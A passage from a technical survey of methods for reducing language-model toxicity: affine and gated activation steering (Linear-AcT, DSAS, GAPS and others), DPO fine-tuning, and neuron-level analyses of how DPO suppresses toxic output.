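All four methods add a vector to the activations. Rodríguez and colleagues showed that most such methods, and AurA's scaling too, are special cases of an affine map, which multiplies each coordinate's value $a$ by one number and adds another:

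$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta .$$

| Method | Multiplier $\omega$ | Constant $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | Strength × difference between two prompts |
| CAA, and ITI with means | 1 | Strength × difference of means |
| ITI with a classifier | 1 | Strength × classifier's direction |
| AurA | 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) | 0 |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted | Fitted |

Linear-AcT (linear activation transport), the method proposed by Rodríguez and colleagues, fits both a scale and a shift, aiming to match the distribution of toxic activations to the non-toxic one in spread as well as average. They argue that a constant shift alone can push activations outside the range that occurred in training, which may harm both the steering and the model's general performance.

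The fit uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. For a single coordinate, with cost equal to the squared distance moved, the cheapest plan preserves order. The lowest toxic value goes to the lowest non-toxic value, the median to the median and the highest to the highest. Linear-AcT approximates this plan with a straight line:

1. Run equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, and average each coordinate over the tokens of each sentence.
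2. Sort the toxic values $a_{(i)}$ and the non-toxic values $b_{(i)}$ from lowest to highest.
3. Pair the values by rank and fit the line that predicts $b_{(i)}$ from $a_{(i)}$ with the smallest squared error.
4. Apply the first layer's maps, run the sentences again, and fit the next layer's maps to the new activations.

The line in step 3 has

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\,\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^{\,2}},\qquad \beta=m_b-\omega\, m_a ,$$

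where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means and the tildes mark deviations from them. (Rodríguez and colleagues print the squared non-toxic deviations in the denominator, apparently by mistake, since that value doesn't minimise the error.) The slope equals the ratio of the two spreads, $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, times the correlation between the sorted lists. If the distributions have the same shape, this correlation is close to 1 and the slope is simply the ratio of the spreads. If the spreads are equal as well, the slope is 1 and the map reduces to adding the difference of means.

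Linear-AcT's strength setting, $\lambda$, has a natural scale. A value between 0 and 1 moves each activation that fraction of the way to its mapped position, so 1 moves it fully from the toxic distribution to the non-toxic one. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this scale by steering Gemma-2-2B to write about seven concepts. The chosen concept appeared most often near $\lambda=1$ with Linear-AcT's affine map, near 2.5 with a plain mean shift and near 5 with ITI.

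For toxicity, however, the fitted slope made little difference. The affine map and a mean shift, both fitted layer by layer in the same way, worked best at $\lambda=1$ and reduced toxicity about equally on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These results support fitting the intervention to the activations, but they don't show that matching the spread is worth the extra parameter.

### One coordinate under three interventions

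To see how the spread matters, suppose one coordinate has a bell-shaped distribution on both toxic and non-toxic text. On toxic text its mean is 3 and its spread (standard deviation) is 2, while on non-toxic text its mean is 1 and its spread is 1.

The affine map has a slope of 1/2 and a constant of 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The mean shift subtracts 2. For AurA's rule, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3-1}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}}\right)=0.814,$$

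where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the factor is 1 − 2(0.814 − 0.5) = 0.37. The last two columns of the table give the mean and spread of all toxic and all harmless values after each intervention.

| Intervention | Toxic token at 5 | Harmless token at 1 | All toxic values | All harmless values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 3 ± 2 | 1 ± 1 |
| Affine map, $0.5a-0.5$ | 2 | 0 | 1 ± 1 | 0 ± 0.5 |
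| Mean shift, $a-2$ | 3 | −1 | 1 ± 2 | −1 ± 1 |
| AurA-style scaling, $0.37a$ | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

Only the affine map gives toxic tokens exactly the mean and spread of non-toxic ones. The mean shift corrects the mean but leaves the spread at 2, so the strongly toxic token ends at 3, which is still high for non-toxic text.

Scaling also comes close, but only because the non-toxic mean is near zero. If every value were 10 higher, the outputs of the affine map and the mean shift would also be 10 higher, but scaling would turn a toxic 15 into 5.6, far below the usual values for toxic or non-toxic text. Scaling therefore suits neurons whose activations stay near zero on ordinary text better than coordinates of the residual stream, which can have any average.

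All three interventions also change the harmless token, although its value of 1 is exactly average for non-toxic text and needs no correction. Scaling lowers it by 0.6 standard deviations of the non-toxic distribution, the affine map by 1 and the mean shift by 2. The affine map is the right correction for a token from the toxic distribution, so it overcorrects a token that was never toxic.

Matching the spread as well as the mean can disturb harmless tokens more than shifting the mean alone. If the two spreads are swapped, so that toxic values have a spread of 1 and non-toxic values a spread of 2, the affine map becomes $2a-5$ and moves the harmless token from 1 to −3, whereas the mean shift moves it only to −1. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the narrower toxic distribution as typical when the goal is to remove a behaviour. To limit the damage, they leave unchanged any value outside the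 range of the toxic examples. With a few hundred examples, that range would be about 0 to 6 here, so a harmless −1 would stay where it is, but a harmless 1 would still move.

### Feedback across layers and several directions

Steering at one layer may not close the gap between toxic and non-toxic averages for good, because later layers change the representation again. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compare ordinary steering to a control system that responds only to the current error, which typically leaves a small permanent error. They borrow the standard engineering remedy, a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, to compute the vector for layer $k$:

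$$u_k=K_p\,r_k+K_i\sum_{j<k} r_j+K_d\,(r_k-r_{k-1}).$$

Here $r_k$ is the difference of means, or gap, that remains at layer $k$ after steering the earlier layers, and the three $K$s are adjustable weights. The first term is the ordinary steering vector. The second adds up the gaps at earlier layers, which strengthens the correction if a gap persists. The third weakens the correction when the gap is closing, to avoid overshooting. For example, if one coordinate has gaps of −2, −1.5 and −1.2 at three successive layers and the weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the shift at the third layer is about −1.5 instead of −1.2.

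In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as $K_i$ rose from 0 to 0.05 and changed little after that. The feedback operates only while the vectors are computed. During generation, every token gets the same shift at a given layer, whether or not it is toxic.

A single vector may also be too crude because toxicity takes several forms. Suppose insults lie around (2, 0), threats around (0, 2) and non-toxic text around (0, 0). The average toxic point is (1, 1), so the difference-of-means vector is (−1, −1). Adding this vector moves an insult from (2, 0) to (1, −1), which halves the first coordinate but pushes the second away from its non-toxic value of 0.

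Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, replace the single vector with a blend of several. Their method, CHaRS, groups the toxic and non-toxic activations into clusters and uses optimal transport to match toxic clusters to non-toxic ones. Each matched pair has its own vector, from the toxic centre $a_i$ to the non-toxic centre $b_j$. A token's shift is a weighted average of these vectors:

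$$x\;\rightarrow\;x+\alpha\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x)\,(b_j-a_i),\qquad w_{ij}(x)\propto P_{ij}\,e^{-\lVert x-a_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

$P_{ij}$ measures how strongly the transport plan matches the two clusters, and the exponential gives more weight to toxic clusters close to the token. In the example, an insult would get a shift closer to (−2, 0). CHaRS therefore adapts the direction to the input, but because the weights always add up to 1, the shift doesn't fade to zero for harmless tokens.

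### The objection from harmless text

The main objection to steering is that a fixed shift also disturbs harmless text, which is most text. For instance, the last-layer steering that Yang and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B roughly doubled the model's perplexity.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, show how severely steering can disrupt unrelated output. To avoid printing offensive text, they steered a model away from bananas instead of toxicity, and towards sentences that decline a request. They then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With CAA, the model continued as if explaining a piece of software, and with ITI it wrote computer code. At the same strength, neither method stopped the model from mentioning bananas when the prompt was about them.

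Conditional steering answers the objection by multiplying the shift by a gate $g(x)$, which should be close to 0 on harmless text:

$$x\;\rightarrow\;x+\lambda\,g(x)\,v .$$

In CAST (conditional activation steering), which Bruce Lee and colleagues published in 2025, the gate is either 0 or 1. CAST compares the direction of the current representation with a stored condition vector and steers only if their similarity exceeds a threshold. In borderline cases, the choice of threshold therefore determines whether a representation gets the full shift or none.

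### DSAS: a gate for each token

DSAS (dynamically scaled activation steering) allows any gate value between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues released it in December 2025 and revised their paper in July 2026. It implements for steering the selective intervention that Suau and colleagues had only suggested for AurA.

Building and using the gate takes five steps:

1. Collect 32 toxic sentences and 32 non-toxic control sentences. A further 32 non-toxic sentences serve as the target when fitting the steering method itself.
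2. Run the toxic and control sentences through the model, and average the representation at each layer over the tokens of each sentence.
3. Reduce each average to its five main directions of variation. With thousands of coordinates and only 64 sentences, a classifier could otherwise separate the two groups by chance.
4. At each layer, train a logistic regression to separate toxic from control averages. Its output is a probability between 0 and 1.
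5. During generation, apply the regression to each token's representation and multiply the shift by the resulting probability.

The gate works with any steering method because it only determines how far to move from the original representation $x$ towards the steered one, $T(x)$:

$$x\;\rightarrow\;(1-g(x))\,x+g(x)\,T(x).$$

In the one-coordinate example, suppose the gate is 0.95 at the toxic token and 0.05 at the harmless one. The mean shift now moves the toxic 5 to 3.1 and the harmless 1 to 0.9 instead of −1. Doubling the strength moves them to 1.2 and 0.8. The gate therefore allows much stronger steering of toxic tokens with little change to harmless ones.

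Stronger settings are necessary because the steering map is fitted to sentence averages. These averages mix clearly toxic tokens with neutral ones, so they understate the difference between individual toxic and non-toxic tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues estimated that the distance between individual tokens was 2.84 times the distance between sentence averages.

The test prompts for DSAS came from TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity), and the example sentences came from a separate dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives toxicity in per cent, perplexity on Wikipedia and MMLU accuracy. For each method, it shows results at the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%, both relative to the unmodified model. LinEAS is a successor to Linear-AcT that trains the maps for all layers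 together.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 / 13.7 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 10.7 / 74.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 14.3 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 11.1 / 74.3 |
| CAA | 13.7 / 14.3 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 15.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 11.1 / 73.1 |
| CAA + DSAS | 8.6 / 14.2 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 14.8 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 11.0 / 73.0 |
| ITI | 16.5 / 14.0 / 59.8 | 7.0 / 15.0 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 11.0 / 72.7 |
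| ITI + DSAS | 11.8 / 14.1 / 60.0 | 3.2 / 14.9 / 51.5 | 13.8 / 11.1 / 72.7 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 / 14.0 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 14.8 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 11.0 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 / 14.3 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 15.5 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 11.1 / 73.8 |

Adding the gate lowered toxicity for every steering method on every model, by between 18% and 65%, within the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. CAA with DSAS had lower toxicity on all three models than the conditional methods CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAST reached 11.1% toxicity with no loss on MMLU and beat DSAS combined with ITI or LinEAS, but it barely reduced toxicity on Gemma-2-2B.

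Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gate and the LinEAS maps together. When the training objective covered only toxic examples, the gates rose to nearly 1 for all tokens, which is the same as unconditional steering. They restored selectivity by adding a penalty for any change to the control sentences. Joint training reduced toxicity to 0.9% on Gemma-2-2B, but on Qwen2.5-7B it did no better than training the gate separately.

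The gate can't be folded into the model's weights because its value depends on the token. It slowed generation by 2% to 6% compared with plain CAA, which is acceptable if the gate does protect the rest of the model's behaviour.

The two tests measure only part of that protection. Wikipedia passages and exam questions look very different from toxic sentences, so a reasonable gate should stay nearly closed on both. A news report that quotes a slur would be a harder case, because the gate might open even though the text is harmless. The two tests also don't measure the quality of the text that the gate steers. On the banana prompt, CAA with DSAS avoided bananas but drifted into talking about numbered files.

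### GAPS: a gate for each coordinate

CAST and DSAS determine when to steer, but they shift all the coordinates together. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (September 2026) argue that this still changes too much, because some coordinates carry no information about toxicity and others already have a normal value at the current token. Their method adds two gates for each coordinate on top of CAST or DSAS. They call the coordinates neurons, but these are entries of the residual stream, not the feed-forward neurons that AurA and CANS scale.

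The separability gate is computed once, in advance:

1. Record the coordinate on toxic and non-toxic examples and compute its AUROC.
2. Compute how far the AUROC of an uninformative coordinate would typically stray from 0.5 by chance. With $N_1$ toxic and $N_2$ non-toxic examples, this is

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{N_1+N_2+1}{12\,N_1N_2}} .$$

3. Keep the coordinate only if its AUROC differs from 0.5, in either direction, by more than $7\sigma_0$.

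For toxicity, Fereidouni and colleagues use 5,000 examples of each kind. This makes $\sigma_0$ about 0.0058, so the gate keeps coordinates with an AUROC below 0.46 or above 0.54. Many of these are weak signals, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The posterior gate works afresh at each token:

1. Describe the coordinate's toxic values and its non-toxic values by two bell curves, each with its own mean and spread.
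2. Compare the heights of the two curves at the coordinate's current value.
3. Shift the coordinate only if the toxic curve is higher. If the two kinds of text are equally common, this means that the value is more likely to have come from toxic text.

The full update multiplies the steering vector by the token gate from CAST or DSAS and, at each coordinate, by both new gates, so a coordinate changes only if all three gates are open.

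In the one-coordinate example, the AUROC of 0.81 easily passes the separability gate. The two bell curves cross at 2.24, so the posterior gate applies the shift to the toxic 5 but not to the harmless 1. It would also open on about 11% of harmless tokens and stay closed on about 34% of toxic ones. The curves cross again at −1.57, below which the wider toxic curve is higher. A value of −2 would move to −4, even further from both averages, though such low values are rare. A single coordinate would make a poor detector, but the shift acts on many coordinates at once, and their errors won't necessarily fall on the same tokens.

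Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS at layer 15 of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. They had each model continue 500 toxic prompts ten times and measured the share of toxic continuations, a measure that gives much lower figures than AurA's per-prompt one. The limits on perplexity and MMLU were again 5% and 3%, but they scored MMLU by the average probability of the correct answer rather than the share of correct answers.

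| Method | Gemma-3-4B: toxic / perplexity / MMLU | Qwen3-1.7B: toxic / perplexity / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% / 16.06 / 0.586 | 6.42% / 13.43 / 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% / 15.88 / 0.570 | 3.56% / 14.00 / 0.550 |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.14% / 15.70 / 0.569 | 2.12% / 14.02 / 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52% / 15.76 / 0.573 | 4.06% / 13.80 / 0.545 |
| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48% / 16.54 / 0.569 | 2.32% / 14.07 / 0.538 |

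On Gemma-3-4B, adding GAPS to DSAS reduced the number of toxic continuations from 176 to 24 out of 5,000 (3.52% to 0.48%). Most of the reduction came from the posterior gate, which lowered the rate to 1.26% on its own, compared with 2.06% for the separability gate. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the $7\sigma_0$ cut-off using this same combination of model, method and task, which could make the result look better than it should. This bias is probably small, because cut-offs from $5\sigma_0$ to $9\sigma_0$ gave rates between 0.40% and 0.70%.

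These tests also compare DSAS with CAST independently of the DSAS team. The two performed almost equally on Gemma-3-4B, and CAST was slightly better on Qwen3-1.7B. The large advantage for DSAS that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found on Gemma-2-2B may therefore depend on the model or on how they set up CAST.

On Qwen3-1.7B, gating made little difference to the trade-off between toxicity and MMLU. Unconditional steering, CAST, DSAS and the versions with GAPS had similar MMLU scores over most of the toxicity range. The scores diverged only at very strong settings, where GAPS slowed the decline in MMLU. Gating still lowered toxicity in the table because perplexity was the tighter limit. All the steered versions were well inside the MMLU limit, and most were close to the perplexity limit of 14.10. The case for gating on this model therefore rests mainly on perplexity.

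Fereidouni and colleagues also acknowledge that the posterior gate treats toxic and non-toxic text as equally likely, although most text in ordinary use is harmless. If the assumed share of toxic tokens in the one-coordinate example were 10%, the gate would open on 0.8% of harmless tokens instead of 11%, but on only 42% of toxic tokens instead of 66%. They leave the choice of this share to future work.

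## The case for fine-tuning, and what it changes inside the model

Conditional steering needs a separate gate that runs while the model generates text. With fine-tuning, the model can instead learn from examples when to change its output, and it then runs as an ordinary model, with no need to read or alter its activations. Training can also include a penalty for drifting from the original model.

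Many developers already run a training stage that could be used to reduce toxicity. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the open models that used DPO as a key stage of alignment. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), DPO on English pairs alone also reduced toxicity in other languages, across several multilingual models.

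### Learning from good answers and from pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's original training on a chosen set of answers. For each answer, it raises the probability of every token given the tokens before it. SFT makes toxic answers less likely only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to 1. According to *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), SFT differs from DPO because it never contrasts the desired behaviour with the undesired one.

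Supervised fine-tuning on non-toxic text alone may reduce toxicity only slightly and make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small only on the non-toxic answers from a set of pairs. Its average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.51 to 0.45, while its perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 28 to 46 according to their table (34 in their text). Fine-tuning on toxic text can also make a model more toxic. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments, and the share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 38%.

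DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$, each pair has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, here a non-toxic and a toxic one. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began.

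At the start of training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, even if the original model already strongly preferred the harmless answer. Suppose training doubles the probability of the harmless answer and divides the probability of the toxic one by ten. The bracket is then $\log 20$, or about 3, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.55.

The setting $\beta$ controls how far the model moves before the pressure to change fades. With $\beta=0.1$, the pressure drops to a tenth of its starting level when the bracket reaches about 29, which is a factor of about 1.6 per token over a 64-token answer. With $\beta=1$, the same drop happens when the bracket reaches about 2.9, so the model stays closer to the reference.

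The loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions. If the harmless answer became half as likely and the toxic one a fortieth as likely, the loss would again be 0.55, even though the model had moved away from both. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO can suppress the probabilities of both answers too strongly, so the reference model limits drift but does not rule it out. Yang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and added a separate penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, with a weight chosen to preserve the quality of the model's language, but Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity still roughly doubled.

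### DPO's effect on toxic output

Yang and colleagues took their pairs from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs without human raters by prompting GPT-2 Medium with sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred answer in each pair was the model's normal continuation. For the rejected answer, they used a toxicity classifier to push the same model towards toxic text.

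On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO with these pairs lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Steering along the direction of a toxicity classifier lowered it only to 0.335, at about the same perplexity. Yang and colleagues also measured F1, which compares the words in the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with those in the real continuations. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the original and the share of the original's words that occur in the model's text. The untreated model scored only 0.225, because a sentence can continue in many ways. DPO barely changed the score, to 0.221, while steering reduced it to 0.187.

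DPO also produced lower toxicity than steering on the other three models, though on Gemma-2-2B the gap was small (0.245 against 0.260). Steering caused a large loss in F1 only on Llama. Increasing the steering strength on Llama did not close the toxicity gap with DPO, since toxicity was still 0.267 when perplexity had reached 34.

Two later studies found reductions of similar size. Sepahvand and colleagues lowered average toxicity from 0.486 to 0.244 on Gemma-2B, with no loss in MMLU accuracy. Wehner and Fritz lowered the share of toxic responses from 23% to 11% on Gemma-3-1B, although they trained the model only once and tested it on 100 prompts.

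### Lee and colleagues: bypassing toxic neurons

To find out where the toxicity had gone, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear classifier, or probe, on GPT-2 Medium's last-layer residual stream to obtain a toxicity direction. They then identified the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of them from the last layer lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

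DPO left these vectors in place. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, but the toxic neurons activated less. Lee and colleagues traced this drop to an offset, a fairly consistent shift of the residual stream away from the region where those neurons activate.

The toy model from the first section shows how an offset works. The insult neuron has $k=(1,0)$, so its activation on the toxic token (2, 1) is 2. If earlier layers move the token to (0.5, 1), the activation falls to 0.5 without any change to the neuron.

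In GPT-2, the offset came from very small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset but still contributed to it, because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If training adds $-d$ to the value vector of a neuron with an activation of −0.1, the neuron's output changes by $+0.1d$. Lee and colleagues added Llama-2-7B in the published version of their paper and found that this larger model's gates turned the toxic vectors off instead.

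To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the $k$ vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO-trained GPT-2. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse. This is strong evidence that DPO had not removed the model's ability to write toxic text.

The return of toxicity is weaker evidence that DPO had worked mainly by reducing those neurons' activations. In the toy example, multiplying $k$ by ten raises the activation from 0.5 to 5, well above the original 2. Amplifying a few toxic neurons that strongly could restore toxicity even if DPO had reduced it in some other way.

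### Testing the explanation by activation patching

Yang and colleagues tested the explanation in the other direction. If DPO works by quieting toxic neurons, then quieting the same neurons by the same amount in the original model should reproduce most of the effect. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another:

1. Run the DPO-trained model on the 1,199 test prompts, and average each neuron's activation over the prompts and 20 generated tokens.
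2. Choose a set of neurons.
3. Run the original model on the same prompts, changing only those neurons' activations to match the averages from the DPO-trained model.
4. Compare the fall in toxicity with the fall that DPO itself achieved.

Patching the 256 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488. DPO lowered it to 0.241, so patching these neurons alone reproduced 3.1% of DPO's effect (0.008/0.255). Yang and colleagues also tried a narrower definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if the ten words its value vector promotes most include at least one recognisably toxic word.

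| Share of DPO's reduction that patching reproduced | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons promoting toxic words (number) | 19.7% (59) | 2.0% (7) | 0.4% (3) | 0.6% (14) |
| 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| All four neuron groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Quieting the toxic neurons comes closest to matching DPO on GPT-2 Medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues first proposed that these neurons explain the drop in toxicity. Even there, quieting them reproduces less than a quarter of the drop, so it is clearly not enough to produce DPO's effect.

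However, these percentages don't show how much each part contributed to the total effect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the model always produces its most probable token, so a change in the token probabilities affects the output only if it puts a different token first. Several small changes together can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. On Llama, patching about 61,000 neurons that write in the toxic direction also lowered toxicity only to 0.488, the same level as patching 256. The toxic neurons could still matter more in combination with others than they do alone.

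### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how far each neuron moves the residual stream along the toxicity direction. This contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by its value vector's alignment with that direction, which is positive if the vector points towards toxicity and negative if it points away. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less toxicity than before, and the others contributed more.

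The neurons that contributed less fall into four groups, based on whether their alignment and original activation were positive or negative. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Alignment | Activation before → after DPO | Contribution before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | +1 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative | +1 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.10 → −0.12 |
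| Anti-toxic, positive | −1 | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.50 → −0.55 |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −1 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.10 → 0.08 |

Activations fall in the two toxic-aligned groups and rise in the two anti-toxic groups. Lee and colleagues had considered only the first group. Negative activations are too common to ignore, occurring in about 87% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium and half in the three larger models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to activation functions that let small negative values through. In the larger models, the gate multiplies that value by a second number, which can also be negative. This probably explains the even split.

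Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did on GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, but less on Llama-3.1-8B (0.278 against 0.241 for DPO) and Gemma-2-2B (0.260 against 0.245). The patched models also lost more F1 than the DPO-trained ones. On Llama, F1 fell to 0.207 with patching and 0.221 with DPO. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that contributed more toxicity after DPO, toxicity rose on all four models, reaching 0.853 on GPT-2 Medium. Whether a neuron's contribution to toxicity rises or falls therefore does affect what the model writes.

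Patching the four groups affects over half of the neurons, but Llama's perplexity stayed at its original level. The patch therefore presumably shifts each activation by the average difference and leaves the variation between tokens intact.

The success of the four groups is less surprising given that Yang and colleagues chose these neurons by the effect they wanted to reproduce. Patching them applies all of DPO's changes that reduce toxicity and none of those that increase it, which is probably why the result can be better than DPO itself. Patching every neuron, including those whose changes increase toxicity, would be a cleaner test of how much of DPO's effect passes through the feed-forward layers.

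The four groups may also be just a way of sorting neurons, since nothing here shows that they are separate mechanisms. Each group is one combination of two signs, so the same four groups would exist after any training that changed activations. On Llama, each group holds between 24% and 26% of the neurons that contributed less toxicity after training, which is what random signs would produce. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's alignment with toxicity and the change in its activation (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the changes as largely random. DPO seems to make a very large number of small changes that, taken together, lean slightly in one direction.

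The labels also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. For GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues tried three directions, which corresponded roughly to strong profanity, milder insults and sexual terms. Of the value vectors, 74.7% were toxic-aligned on at least one direction and anti-toxic on another, compared with the 75% expected if the signs were random. A neuron that counts as anti-toxic for insults may therefore promote sexual language.

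### Moving many neurons slightly

Yang and colleagues used their analysis to design activation editing, a method that needs no fine-tuning. It changes the activations of a chosen share of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those of toxic-aligned neurons and raising those of anti-toxic ones. In a toxic-aligned neuron, for example, it multiplies a positive activation by 0.99 and a negative one by 1.01. Unlike patching, it requires only the toxicity direction, not knowledge of what DPO would have done.

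Changes this small can matter if they all push the same way. Suppose 250,000 neurons each contribute +1 or −1 unit to the toxicity direction. Shifting every contribution by 0.01 in the non-toxic direction changes the total by 2,500 units. If the shifts were in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically change by about 5 units.

The table gives toxicity and F1 for each model. For Mistral-7B, Yang and colleagues report slightly different figures in their appendix, including a DPO toxicity of 0.221 instead of 0.191, but the ranking is the same.

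| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 / 0.193 | 0.496 / 0.225 | 0.488 / 0.231 | 0.507 / 0.221 |
| Steering with the probe | 0.310 / 0.191 | 0.335 / 0.187 | 0.260 / 0.228 | 0.350 / 0.220 |
| DPO | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.241 / 0.221 | 0.245 / 0.228 | 0.191 / 0.223 |
| Editing 55% of neurons | 0.203 / 0.183 | 0.241 / 0.196 | 0.216 / 0.210 | 0.125 / 0.202 |
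| Editing 80% of neurons | 0.123 / 0.179 | 0.045 / 0.186 | 0.199 / 0.188 | 0.038 / 0.179 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that editing outperforms DPO, with only a slight loss in F1. Editing does reduce toxicity more at the higher setting, where Llama's score falls to 0.045. At the 55% setting, it only ties with DPO on Llama's toxicity, and F1 falls by 13%, compared with 2% for DPO. Perplexity is better with editing, at about 7, than with DPO, at about 15. Which method does less damage to Llama therefore depends on whether one trusts perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts existing text, or F1, which measures the text it writes itself.

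A second version replaces the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". It also reduced toxicity on all four models, but it was less reliable. On Llama, editing 80% of neurons this way raised perplexity from 7 to about 340.

When Yang and colleagues changed 50% of neurons by 5% each, toxicity fell less on every model than when they changed 55% of neurons by 1% each. On Mistral, the toxicity scores were 0.264 and 0.125 respectively. This fits poorly with the idea that small pushes simply add up, because the larger changes should then have had a much stronger effect. Activation editing clearly reduces toxicity, but that doesn't confirm that DPO works in the same way.

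### Whether DPO only masks toxicity

Because DPO spreads small changes across the model, Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful capabilities from the original training are "merely thinly masked". They suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the model, not just in the toxic neurons, could bring the toxicity back. Their patching experiments show that DPO's effect involves far more than a few neurons but don't test whether small disruptions undo it. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons could also be hard to undo, since no single neuron would matter much. The best evidence for a thin mask is still Lee and colleagues' experiment, which restored GPT-2's toxicity through seven neurons, but that change was targeted rather than random.

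Some later findings also suggest that the original representations survive. Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on Gemma-3-1B after DPO that could still separate toxic from non-toxic responses, with an AUROC of 0.77. But a model may need to represent toxicity to avoid it, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model would readily produce toxic text.

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, agree that DPO is shallow but describe the change as a single direction. Their argument starts from the way a model chooses its next token. It scores each token by the product of the final representation $h$ and that token's embedding $e$, so for two candidate tokens

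$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=h\cdot(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}).$$

The quickest way to favour the preferred token is to move $h$ along the difference between the two embeddings. Raina and colleagues argue from this that DPO acts much like a steering vector. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the same derivation but notes that the identity covers only one choice between two next tokens, and that treating the whole effect as a shift is a local approximation. Different pairs of tokens also have different embedding differences, so the algebra alone can't show that DPO moves $h$ the same way for all prompts.

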